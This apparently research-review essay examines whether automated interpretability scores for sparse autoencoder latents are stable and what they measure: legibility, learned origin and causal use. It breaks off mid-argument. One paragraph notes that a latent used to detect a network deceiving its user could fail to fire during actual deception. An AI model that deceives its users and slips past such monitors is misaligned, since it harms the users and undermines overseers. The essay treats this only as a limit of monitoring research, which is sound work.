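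Mean scores were generally steady across draws, but mean simulation scores were not. Pythia's were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for the five draws. With 239 latents, independent sampling should move the mean by only about 0.02. The draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, where the means ranged from 0.46 to −0.13. Something about each draw must have affected nearly all latents in the same way. Perhaps the program picked the same positions in every latent's list of 100 passages.

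The ICC for draws counts such a shared shift as instability of the individual latents. Using the published means and standard deviations to remove the shift raises the simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still very poor, and the chance-level overlap of the top tens doesn't depend on the shift. The latents therefore do change rank between draws, even if the negative coefficients exaggerate how much.

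### Other reasons for a low coefficient

When Van der Ben and colleagues drew new passages from the same corpus, that was enough to bring the simulation ICC to about zero, so a low ICC across corpora is no evidence of specialised latents. Specialisation could still lower the ICC across corpora, since a latent for source code should score differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

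A latent's score can also stay steady across corpora while its apparent meaning changes. One Pythia latent got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. An Apertus latent scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on all four corpora, with descriptions ranging from headings and titles to assembly code. In such cases the score is fairly reliable, but it doesn't show which description is right.

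The ICC also falls when latents differ little in their true scores. If run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the ICC is 0.96 when true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.5 when true scores also have one of 0.05. This happened with detection on Apertus. The published figures imply that one latent's score typically moved by about 0.05 between draws, which is one changed answer out of twenty, and by about 0.11 between corpora. The ICC was still far lower for draws (0.07 against 0.41) because the latents' scores were so close together in the experiment on draws.

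Fuzzing looks worst, but its mean scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance and far below the median that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found with a different set-up. A scorer this close to chance can't rank latents consistently, so these results may reflect this version of fuzzing more than the method in general. The simulation test was also unusual, because the printed prompt requests one number per passage instead of one per token.

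### Claims about one latent

A single run on a couple of dozen passages is a poor basis for saying that one latent is more interpretable than another. Averaging helps if the ICC is above zero. The average of $m$ independent runs has a reliability of

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1 + (m-1)R}.$$

Reaching 0.75 for detection would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Larger tests should have a similar effect to more draws. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used 200 passages per latent, ten times as many as this experiment. SAEBench lacks this advantage because it uses only 14 windows per latent.

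One can also test whether the description itself is stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes resampling the text many times with replacement, labelling the unit each time, and reporting how often each label appears. This would reveal the latent whose description is about bacteria on one corpus and computer viruses on another. Comparing the wording of descriptions isn't enough to predict whether scores will be stable, as the algebra latent shows.

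Repeating the scoring does not make a score more valid. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks how often a latent fires on newly generated passages that should activate it. Eight of the latents studied had automated scores above 0.9 but fired on none of their generated passages, although the way the passages began may explain this for three of them. In a sample of eight latents that scored 0.6 or less but fired on at least 80 per cent of such passages, most looked interpretable on inspection.

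### Claims about a whole SAE, and about designs

An SAE's average score can be precise even when most of its latents' scores are not, so Chanin's results and the earlier study's can both be right. Chanin found that the average score of one SAE varied by only 0.004 between runs, but that average covers 1,000 latents, and most of the noise in individual scores cancels. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation of the average was 0.002. If the latents' errors are independent, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a single latent, or nearly one window in fourteen.

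Scores are that precise only when the method stays fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues measured a mean detection score of 0.61 for a Pythia SAE in one experiment and 0.69 for the same SAE in another, depending on the text and how they chose passages. The gap is five times the 0.016 that Chanin counts as a real difference between two SAEs scored the same way. Two papers that use different methods could easily report such a gap for the same SAE.

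Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices account for more of the variance in scores than the SAE's design does. In their appendix, design accounts for 0 to 3 per cent, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounts for 15. The draw accounts for about half of the variance in simulation, and the corpus for about half or more in detection. (The main text gives somewhat different figures, such as 59 instead of 50 per cent for the draw in Pythia's simulation scores.) The five listed sources add up to about 100 per cent without including differences between latents, so these are not shares of all the variance. Comparing designs may still be useful, because averaging over hundreds of latents reduces the noise in individual latents but not a difference between designs.

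A more serious problem is that the best design depends on which score is used. On Apertus, a BatchTopK SAE (a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens) had the highest mean detection score, 0.70 against 0.62 for both other designs, but the lowest mean simulation score, 0.51 against 0.68 and 0.64. The detection gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not small, although the main text calls all the differences on Apertus small.

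Chanin also finds that the automated score distinguishes poorly between SAEs. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored them at 28 points in training. The differences between SAEs were 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations between checkpoints, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error. In a second experiment, Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. The variant accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the automated score, and the highest-scoring variant was not the same in all three repetitions. This noise comes from training, so rescoring a finished SAE can't reveal it. A gap of 0.016 may therefore be a real difference between two particular SAEs but not between their designs.

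These objections may not explain larger gaps. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output. They used the same explainer, scorer and number of passages for both. Transcoders with an added linear shortcut scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than SAEs on fuzzing and detection in all five comparisons, which covered four language models. With 500 latents on each side, sampling error in such a difference should be about one point. The transcoders also scored 0.09 to 0.19 higher on simulation, though on only 50 latents. Because all three scores agree across several models, the ranking is unlikely to be the result of sampling luck.

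## Legibility, learned origin and causal use

Researchers want a latent to have three properties: a reader can predict where it fires, its firing reflects something the network learned, and the network uses it. Automated scores test only the first, even if they are the same on every corpus, in every draw and with every explainer. They could still be evidence for the other two if the three properties usually occur together, but the definitions don't guarantee that they do.

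### The three properties

The SAE's layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part turns a text $t$ into an activation vector $x(t)$, and the upper part turns that vector into a prediction $F(x)$. (A real transformer has one vector per token, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The latent computes its activation $a(t)$ from $x(t)$, and its decoder direction $d$ has length 1.

Legibility is how well a short description lets a reader predict $a(t)$ on new text. An automated score estimates this from one description, one scorer and one set of passages, and the estimate can be far off. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons on purpose-built sentences in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. All the descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, but the neurons fired on only 64 per cent of the words and phrases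 that the descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the words and phrases on which the neurons fired.

A latent has learned origin if its firing pattern depends on what training did to the lower weights. One can test this by randomizing those weights, training a new SAE on the resulting activations, and looking for a latent that fires on the same text. If such a latent exists, the pattern did not require training the lower weights.

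A latent has causal use if changing its value, which turns $F(x)$ into $F(x + \delta d)$, changes what the upper part does in a way that an equally large push in a random direction would not. Without that comparison almost every latent would qualify, because a big enough push in most directions changes the output. Huang and colleagues use a stricter test. They give the network the prompt "The year after Y is" and replace a neuron's value with the one it takes when Y is a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the network should now give the answer for that other year.

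A latent can have a specific effect even if the words it promotes vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes value-like latents, which are tied to much the same information in any context, from pointer-like latents, where only the function stays constant. For instance, a latent that helped the network copy an earlier name would promote different names in different texts.

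A latent's causal use also depends on which output is measured. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) matches latents with the same physical role across SAEs trained from four different seeds, then removes them. For several roles, removal changed the error in the network's estimate of direction by at most 0.05 degrees, which did not meet the paper's criteria for a causal effect. Removing a latent for brightness changed the error by 11.6 to 14.8 degrees. The latents with little effect on the direction estimate might still matter for another output.

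### Each property without the other two

A latent that fires on the token "span" wherever it occurs is perfectly legible, but it may not reflect anything the model learned in training. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so an encoder row can easily pick out "span" even if its embedding is random. The latent also has no causal use if no later layer responds to its decoder direction.

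For learned origin alone, consider an example from Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. A small MLP approximates $x^2$ by adding up ten neurons:

$$x^2 \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k\,\text{ReLU}(a_k x + b_k).$$

Training sets the slopes $a_k$ and offsets $b_k$, so the ten activations reflect what the network learned. But the output depends on only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, the one given by the weights $w_k$. A latent whose decoder direction is perpendicular to that one has no effect on the output. Its activation is a jagged function of $x$ that may have no short description.

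The post describes a hypothetical larger version, with 80,000 such functions packed into 40,000 neurons. The unread directions would tend to be active on the same subtasks as the directions that matter, and the examples that activate them most strongly would look partly meaningful, so a researcher could easily mistake them for parts of the computation.

A latent can have causal use without being legible or having a learned origin. Suppose engineers set a network's lower weights at random, freeze them, and train only the upper part. Suppose also that some latent fires on a mixture of contexts that nobody can describe. If that mixture helps predict the next token, the upper part will learn to rely on it, and changing the latent will change the predictions in a consistent way, even though the lower part has learned nothing.

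### How monosemanticity differs

A monosemantic latent is specific, meaning that it fires only when one concept is present, but it may not fire every time that concept is present. The Arabic-script latent described by Bricken and colleagues has a correlation of 0.74 with the presence of Arabic script, and it repeatedly fails to fire on the prefix "al-", where a second latent fires instead. To be legible, a latent must also fire reliably when its concept is present, because otherwise a reader who knows only the concept will predict firings that don't occur.

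A polysemantic unit can be legible if its description lists everything it responds to. But people may fail to spot the single concept behind a monosemantic latent. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One fired mostly on letters and another on digits. They could see no rule for the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

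Monosemanticity doesn't imply learned origin or causal use. The "span" latent has it in full.

### Why a text-based score cannot settle causal use

The argument has three premises.

1. A text-based score depends only on passages of text, the latent's activations on them, and the description that the scorer tests against them.
2. On a given text, the activations at a layer depend only on the weights before that layer.
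3. It is possible to change the network after that layer so that nothing reads the latent's decoder direction.

It follows that a latent's causal use can fall to zero while its score stays exactly the same.

The first premise follows from how the scores are computed, which is why Paulo and colleagues call the scores correlational. An explainer that also sees which next tokens a latent promotes might write a different description after the change, but any given description would get the same score.

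The second premise requires the text to be fixed. If the network wrote the test passages, its later weights would affect them. An ordinary SAE also stays the same when the later weights change, because its training uses only activations. End-to-end SAEs, which *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) proposes, are an exception because their training also uses the network's output, so different later weights would lead to different latents. Once such an SAE is trained, though, the argument applies to its latents too.

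For the third premise, replace the upper part $F$ with

$$F'(x) = F\big(x - (d \cdot x)\,d\big),$$

which removes whatever part of the vector lies along $d$ before anything else happens. Adding $\delta d$ to $x$ now makes no difference, since the first step removes it again. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, one can do this by changing a single matrix, the one that writes the MLP's activations to the residual stream. Suppose that a latent fires with strength 6 on French text and that each unit adds 0.5 to the network's score for "le" as the next token. Setting the latent to zero lowers that score by 3. After the change to the matrix it lowers it by nothing, while the latent fires on French text exactly as before.

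Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that a network's hidden activations can vary widely while its behaviour stays the same. Adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero does not change the output for any input. They also altered the hidden activations of a handwritten-digit classifier on 1,024 images until the activations, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

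Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a related result that holds even if researchers also record the network's outputs. Let $V$ be the set of directions in which the recorded activation vectors differ from one another. Take a recorded vector $x_1$ and any vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

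The added term is zero on every recorded vector, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ fit the record equally well. But if an edit $u$ points partly outside $V$, its effects under $F$ and $F_\zeta$ differ by $\zeta \cdot u$, which can be any number depending on the choice of $\zeta$. The record therefore can't determine the size or sign of such an edit's effect.

How widely the proof applies depends on the recorded activations. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most eleven prompts, whose activation vectors can differ in at most ten directions, so nearly all of a typical edit lay outside $V$. Activations recorded on millions of tokens vary in many more directions, so the proof applies less widely to them. The simpler argument doesn't have this limit, because text-based scores don't depend on the outputs at all.

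Despite both arguments, anyone with the network's weights can measure a latent's causal effect by changing the latent and observing the output, or estimate the effect from the gradient of the output. Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B in which association and causal effect differ. They ranked latents by a statistical measure of their association with the network's answers on prompts such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which the network gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed that probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards to illustrate the difference.

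### The matching argument for learned origin

If a latent in a trained network and a latent in a random network fire on the same tokens with the same strengths, any description gets the same score for both, because the score depends only on the description and the activations. The score therefore can't show that the trained network had to learn anything to produce the pattern.

This argument is weaker in one respect, because we can't always find a random network that reproduces a latent's firing, whereas we can always alter the later weights to cut the latent off. Finding one is easy for "span", and Bricken and colleagues found a latent for that token after shuffling their model's weights. A random network seems much less likely to produce a latent that separates base64 strings containing text from other base64 strings. Only experiments can show which latents the argument applies to.

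Regularities in the data can also produce latents that are more interesting than single-token ones. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The network treats the two as independent and has learned nothing about the curve. Its activations still follow a transformed version of the curve, and an SAE could devote a latent to each short stretch of it. Each latent would have a clear description, "inputs on this stretch of the curve", but that description would reflect the data rather than anything the network has learned.

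### Does training link legibility to use?

Training adjusts a network's lower layers only through their effect on the output, so whatever those layers have learned to compute must have been useful to the upper layers at some point. Space in the activation vector is also limited, and unused signals interfere with useful ones. One might therefore expect a trained network to represent mostly what it uses, which would make a high interpretability score decent evidence of a latent's causal use.

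The best theoretical support for this comes from Braun and colleagues. They study linear networks with two layers, where many different pairs of weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ solve a task equally well. Suppose that random noise disturbs the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss on $P$ training inputs, collected in a matrix $X$, is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1 X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

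where $c$ is the same for all solutions. The first term is the total activity of the hidden layer, so any activity that the output doesn't need makes the network more fragile. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero shows why. Normally it does no harm, but if noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs that weight, a neuron with activity $h$ adds an error with an expected square of $\sigma^2 h^2$. The solutions that best resist such noise drop the irrelevant activity, and the task's data then determine which inputs look alike in the hidden layer. Nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly: with unread neurons added, their test error rose faster under noise.

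Some evidence from language models also supports this. Bricken and colleagues compared two latents from separately trained models that fire on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, and both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in such citations. Their estimated effects on the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated, but the effects differ only for tokens that neither latent affects much.

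So a score may well be evidence of use in trained networks, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured, because the theory doesn't guarantee the link. Braun and colleagues call the link "an inductive bias rather than a general principle". They find that neither resistance to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data produces it.

Transformers give a further reason for doubt. In the networks Braun and colleagues studied, information reaches the hidden layer only through trained weights, and training can shrink those weights if the information is useless. In a transformer's residual stream, the token's embedding stays in the sum unless some layer cancels it, so information about the input is present by default, whether or not later layers use it.

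In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. With probability one, different prompts lead to different activation vectors at the last token. The proof covers networks with random weights as well as trained ones. They found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying candidates for each token in turn until one matches.

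The proof doesn't imply that every property of the text can become a latent. An SAE's encoder can detect only what a weighted sum and a threshold can separate from the rest, and two vectors can differ in ways that these operations can't separate. But the proof does show that we can't conclude the network uses some information about the text just because a layer contains it.

SAE training also does not favour the features that the network uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that an SAE may use much of its capacity on features that matter little for the network's performance. This problem would disappear if the activations consisted of a small, fixed set of features that the network uses, because the SAE would then find those, but whether they do is part of the dispute.

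Even if trained networks use most of what they represent, the latents that are easiest to describe could be exceptions. Token identity, for example, is very easy to describe, and the residual stream carries it forward without extra computation. Researchers have to intervene on both high-scoring and low-scoring latents to learn whether the high-scoring ones have more causal use. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader proposes this kind of test for separating features of the model from features of the dataset. A reply defending the post agrees that its examples are "not a knockdown argument" against studying activations.

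### Two hard cases

One latent in a dictionary from Bricken and colleagues fires on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. It is fairly legible, but it seems a strange thing for a network to detect unless we also consider its effect on the next word. The latent makes "magnetic", "coupling", "electron" and "scattering" more likely, and papers on materials science often use such words after "the". Helping to predict technical noun phrases would also explain why the latent sometimes fires on "each" and "with" in similar places.

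One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The latent for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra text promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for text on gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". In these examples, finer differences in when the latents fire come with finer differences in which words they promote.

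By the definitions above, the materials-science latent is legible and appears to have causal use. Its learned origin is less certain. The latent combines the current token with the topic, but attention with random weights would also mix some information from earlier words into the vector. The match between when the latent fires and what effect it has doesn't establish learned origin either, because only the upper part of the network determines the effect. Causal use is easier to assess here than in most models because this model has one layer, so its MLP acts almost directly on the next-token prediction. In a deeper model, a latent's main effect may be on later layers, which a list of promoted words can miss.

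In the second case, from Paulo and colleagues, a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text on which it fires has no simple description. Its detection score is 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5, so a user who discarded low-scoring latents could easily lose it.

Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, a latent that causes an easily described property of the output. It fires where words about reputation are likely to come next, so a reader who wants to predict its firing has to work out what the model is about to write. That may take most of the computation the model performs up to that layer. Such latents may be fairly common, since latents with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to describe by their effects.

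This case also shows that a score can understate legibility. By definition, legibility depends on the best short description of a latent, but the score tests only the one the explainer wrote. "Fires just before words about reputation" might score higher than a description of the preceding text, at least if the scorer is good at predicting the next word.

*From Input to Output* (2026) addresses cases like these by giving each latent three separately scored descriptions. One covers the text that activates the latent, one covers its effect on the output, and one covers the relation between the two. To score the first, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not. To score the third, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports a connection. The first two scores correspond roughly to legibility and causal use,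 but no score tests for learned origin.

### Which purposes need which property

The properties that matter depend on what someone wants to do with a latent.

| Purpose | Legible firing | Learned origin | Causal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a collection of texts by topic | yes | no | no |
| Flag inputs of a certain kind | yes | no | no |
| Show that the network has learned a property of the data | yes | yes | no |
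| Predict the effect of an edit | no | no | yes |
| Show that the network used a property in a given answer | yes | no | yes |
| Explain how the network produces a behaviour | yes | yes | yes |

For the first two purposes, an automated score measures about the right thing, as long as the test passages resemble the texts that people want to sort. If a latent reliably marks legal contracts, a librarian can use it to find them whether or not the network uses it. Another reader, also in the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, went further and argued that an SAE can be useful even if the network divides things up differently. A defender of the post objected that the same could be said of the network's own neurons, which represent the activations more faithfully than an SAE does. The reader answered that an SAE is valuable mostly because it gives people a readable set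 of components, and that concepts are much harder to identify from the neurons.

Whether a latent used for monitoring needs a functional role depends on what is being monitored. A latent that flags questions about explosives needs only to be legible, because the alarm is about the input. A latent used to warn that the network is about to deceive its user needs a functional role, because the alarm is about what the network will do. A latent that merely fires on text about deception could fail to fire when the network deceives someone, and fire whenever a user asks about a spy novel. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that even monitoring can go wrong if the features have no clean causal relation to the network's computations.

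Predicting what an edit will do requires a description of the latent's effect, not just of when it fires. Huang and colleagues make this point about model editing, where engineers use descriptions to decide which units to change. If a description matches when a unit fires but the network doesn't use the unit for that concept, the edit won't change the behaviour.

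## How regularities in text produce high scores

A latent can get a high score because it fires on something simple in the text, such as one word or one kind of document. A network's activation vectors contain information about both, even if the network has learned very little. For a latent that fires on one word, the description "fires on this word" is correct and deserves its high score. But the name of a topic can score just as high for a latent that fires on only part of that topic, even though the latent does not fire on most texts about it.

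### Common tokens get their own latents

The residual stream carries each token's fixed embedding forward. To test how recognisable the token remains, Dooms and Wilhelm (*Tokenized SAEs*, 2025) ran 38,000 prompts through several language models. They compared the vector at each prompt's last token with the vectors the same model produces when it processes each token of its vocabulary alone. In more than 20 per cent of prompts, at every layer, the nearest single-token vector belonged to the prompt's own last token or to a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital letter. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the vector for the whole prompt.

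*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found a similar persistence in the middle layers of eight language models. A linear function of the activation vector explained 91 to 95 per cent of the variance in the current token's log frequency, and about as much of the variance in the token's position in the text.

Word frequencies are very uneven, which gives an SAE a reason to spend latents on common tokens. If $p(t)$ is the share of the training text that consists of token $t$, the reconstruction error that training minimises is

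$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 = \sum_t p(t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 \,\big|\, t\big].$$

If a dedicated latent reduces the squared error by one unit each time its token occurs, and that token makes up 4 per cent of the text, the average reduction is 0.04 units per token. A latent for a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would have to reduce the error by 4,000 units each time to match this. A dedicated latent can also increase sparsity by replacing several latents that would otherwise have to fire together.

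Dooms and Wilhelm found the expected signs of this in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. The more common a token was, the more accurately the SAE reconstructed it and the fewer latents it used. They estimate that 35 to 45 per cent of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. The two groups overlap. In layer 8, 76 per cent of the latents activated on single tokens with no context. A minority did not activate on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to have more interesting meanings.

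Of the first 21 latents of the layer-8 SAE, classified by hand, nine fired on a single word or word fragment, including "told", "With" and "Pier". Four more fired on a small set of words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". Across a series of SAEs, each latent responded to fewer tokens as the dictionary grew.

A latent for the word "told" is about as easy to label as any, because the same word is marked in every passage given to the explainer and the scorer only has to check for it. If the latent fires on every "told", the description should score close to 1 on simulation, detection and fuzzing. Harder test passages would not change this, because every passage that contains the word activates the latent. The score correctly measures the latent's legibility in this case, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses the latent.

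### How much a lookup table can predict

To measure how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the current token alone, Bills and colleagues made a table of the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. They then predicted its activation on new text by looking up each token in the table, ignoring the surrounding text.

No other prediction based only on the current token has a higher correlation with the true activations. If $\mu_t$ is the average for token $t$, the correlation satisfies

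$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu_t)}{\text{Var}(a)},$$

which is the share of the variance in activation that the token explains. Take a latent that fires, always equally strongly, on 30 per cent of the occurrences of "stop" and nowhere else. On ordinary text, the table reaches a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. The description "the word 'stop'" gets the same score, and only a description that includes the right context can do better. A score of 0.9 is therefore much more informative if the table gets 0.3 than if it also gets 0.9.

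For each layer of GPT-2 XL, Bills and colleagues compared the scores of GPT-4's usual descriptions, the lookup table, and descriptions that GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the table's highest entries. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores fell with depth. One likely reason is that neurons in later layers depend more on context, which is harder to describe briefly. The table also helped the researchers find neurons that do more than recognise words, including some that respond to similes.

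Anyone who scores SAE latents could add such a table cheaply, since the record of activations already contains everything it needs.

### Separating the token from the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm put a lookup table inside the SAE itself. Their tokenized SAE leaves the encoder unchanged but adds a learned vector for the current token $t$ to the reconstruction:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

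Each token's lookup vector starts training near the activation that the token produces on its own. The latents then have to reconstruct only what the context adds, so a latent for "told" reduces the reconstruction error very little.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25 per cent fewer active latents per token. Fewer than 5 per cent of their latents responded to any single token. On Pythia-1.4B, replacing the activations with an ordinary TopK SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6, 8.1 and 15.5 per cent in the three layers tested, compared with 4.5, 5.5 and 12.1 per cent for tokenized SAEs.

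Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs without knowing which SAE each latent came from. On a scale of complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (a deep meaning), TopK latents averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it. Their consistency, or how well each latent keeps to one pattern, rose from 3.4 to 4.2. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the samples are small.

The network was the same in both cases, so an ordinary SAE has many single-token latents partly because of how it is trained. Such a dictionary therefore doesn't show that single words make up most of what the network represents. Automated scoring also doesn't account for complexity, so a latent for "told" and a latent for an abstract idea get the same score if their descriptions predict equally well.

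### Why context survives random weights

A network doesn't need much training to represent the topic or language of a passage either. The attention part of a layer adds to each position $i$ a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and $V$ is a matrix. (Real models use several such sums at once.) If the network's weights are random and the attention scores are small, the $\alpha_{ij}$ are nearly equal. The output is then roughly $V$ times the average of the vectors so far, so in the first layer it reflects how often each word has occurred.

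Word counts can be enough to identify a text's language. Suppose that ten common tokens each make up 3 per cent of French text and never occur in English, that ten others do the reverse, and that all token embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If we average the embeddings of a 100-token passage, add up the average's components along the ten French directions and subtract those along the ten English ones, the result is about 0.30 for French and −0.30 for English, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A weighted sum and a threshold are therefore enough to tell the languages apart, and an SAE's encoder can compute both. Source code, legal prose and LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical documents) also have characteristic words and symbols, so their averaged embeddings form clusters too.

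The matrix $V$ does not destroy this structure, even if it is random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, give a short derivation. Assume that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

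$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)\,z.$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, so the same few components are active on the same texts with the same strengths. Only their directions have changed, from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$.

For example, let the direction for French be $(1, 0)$, the one for legal text $(0, 1)$ and the one for code $(-1, -1)$. An English contract has legal text at strength 4 and neither of the others, so $x = (0, 4)$. The matrix

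$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the three directions into $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-3, -1)$, and turns $x$ into $(4, 4)$. This is the new legal direction at strength 4. An SAE trained on the transformed vectors could therefore have a latent for legal text that fires on exactly the same passages. The structure would be lost only if $W$ made two directions coincide or shrank one to nothing. A random square matrix almost never does so exactly, although it can bring directions closer together.

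Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the derivation doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues tested these with toy models. They generated 10,000 points from three sparse features squeezed into two dimensions, then passed them through a small MLP with random weights. The points still lay along distinct arms, with fewer points between the arms than before.

In a larger test, SAEs were trained on both the inputs and the outputs of a random MLP. When the inputs were built from sparse features, the SAEs could reconstruct them with far fewer active latents than they needed for random noise. This advantage was much smaller for the MLP's outputs, which suggests that random MLPs produce sparse-looking outputs almost regardless of their input. GloVe word vectors and the Pythia models' embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

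Some of the sparsity an SAE finds may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which source matters more. Sparsity alone isn't enough for a high automated score, because the latent's firing must also match a pattern that a short description can express. Text contains many such patterns, which random noise lacks.

### Patterns that change with the corpus

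Clusters of similar texts can make even arbitrary directions look meaningful. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, several years before SAEs became popular. They used BERT, a language model, to represent each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

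To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. The table shows how often both found a pattern.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| strongest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| strongest response along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| random draw | 29 | 14% |

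Random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns in their strongest examples, so such a pattern is no evidence that a direction has a special role in the network. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how the sentence vectors are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. The farthest sentences therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. The annotators were also eager to see patterns, which probably contributed.

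Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9 per cent showed the trend in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce, so some of the patterns were real.

An automated score might not have exposed the false patterns. If the explainer and the scorer both see sentences from Quora, "questions about the meaning of songs" may predict neuron 221's strongest activations very well. SAEs appear to have the same problem, since the Pythia latent got a description about bacteria on one corpus and computer viruses on another. The BERT result doesn't carry over completely, though, because a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, while an SAE latent is zero on most text. This makes it more practical to examine all of a latent's activations.

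### A latent that covers a tenth of LaTeX

An SAE with many latents can split a cluster among several of them, and the splits need not follow any distinction a reader would recognise. Suppose that 2 per cent of contexts are LaTeX, and that a latent fires on an arbitrary tenth of these and nowhere else. The explainer receives only passages that activate the latent, which are all LaTeX, so it outputs "LaTeX". The scorer then predicts firing for 95 per cent of LaTeX passages and for no other passages.

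Test this description first with random non-firing passages. The scorer is right about 95 per cent of the firing passages. Among the non-firing ones, LaTeX makes up $1.8 / 99.8$, or about 1.8 per cent, and the scorer wrongly flags 95 per cent of those. It is therefore right about 98.3 per cent of the non-firing passages, and

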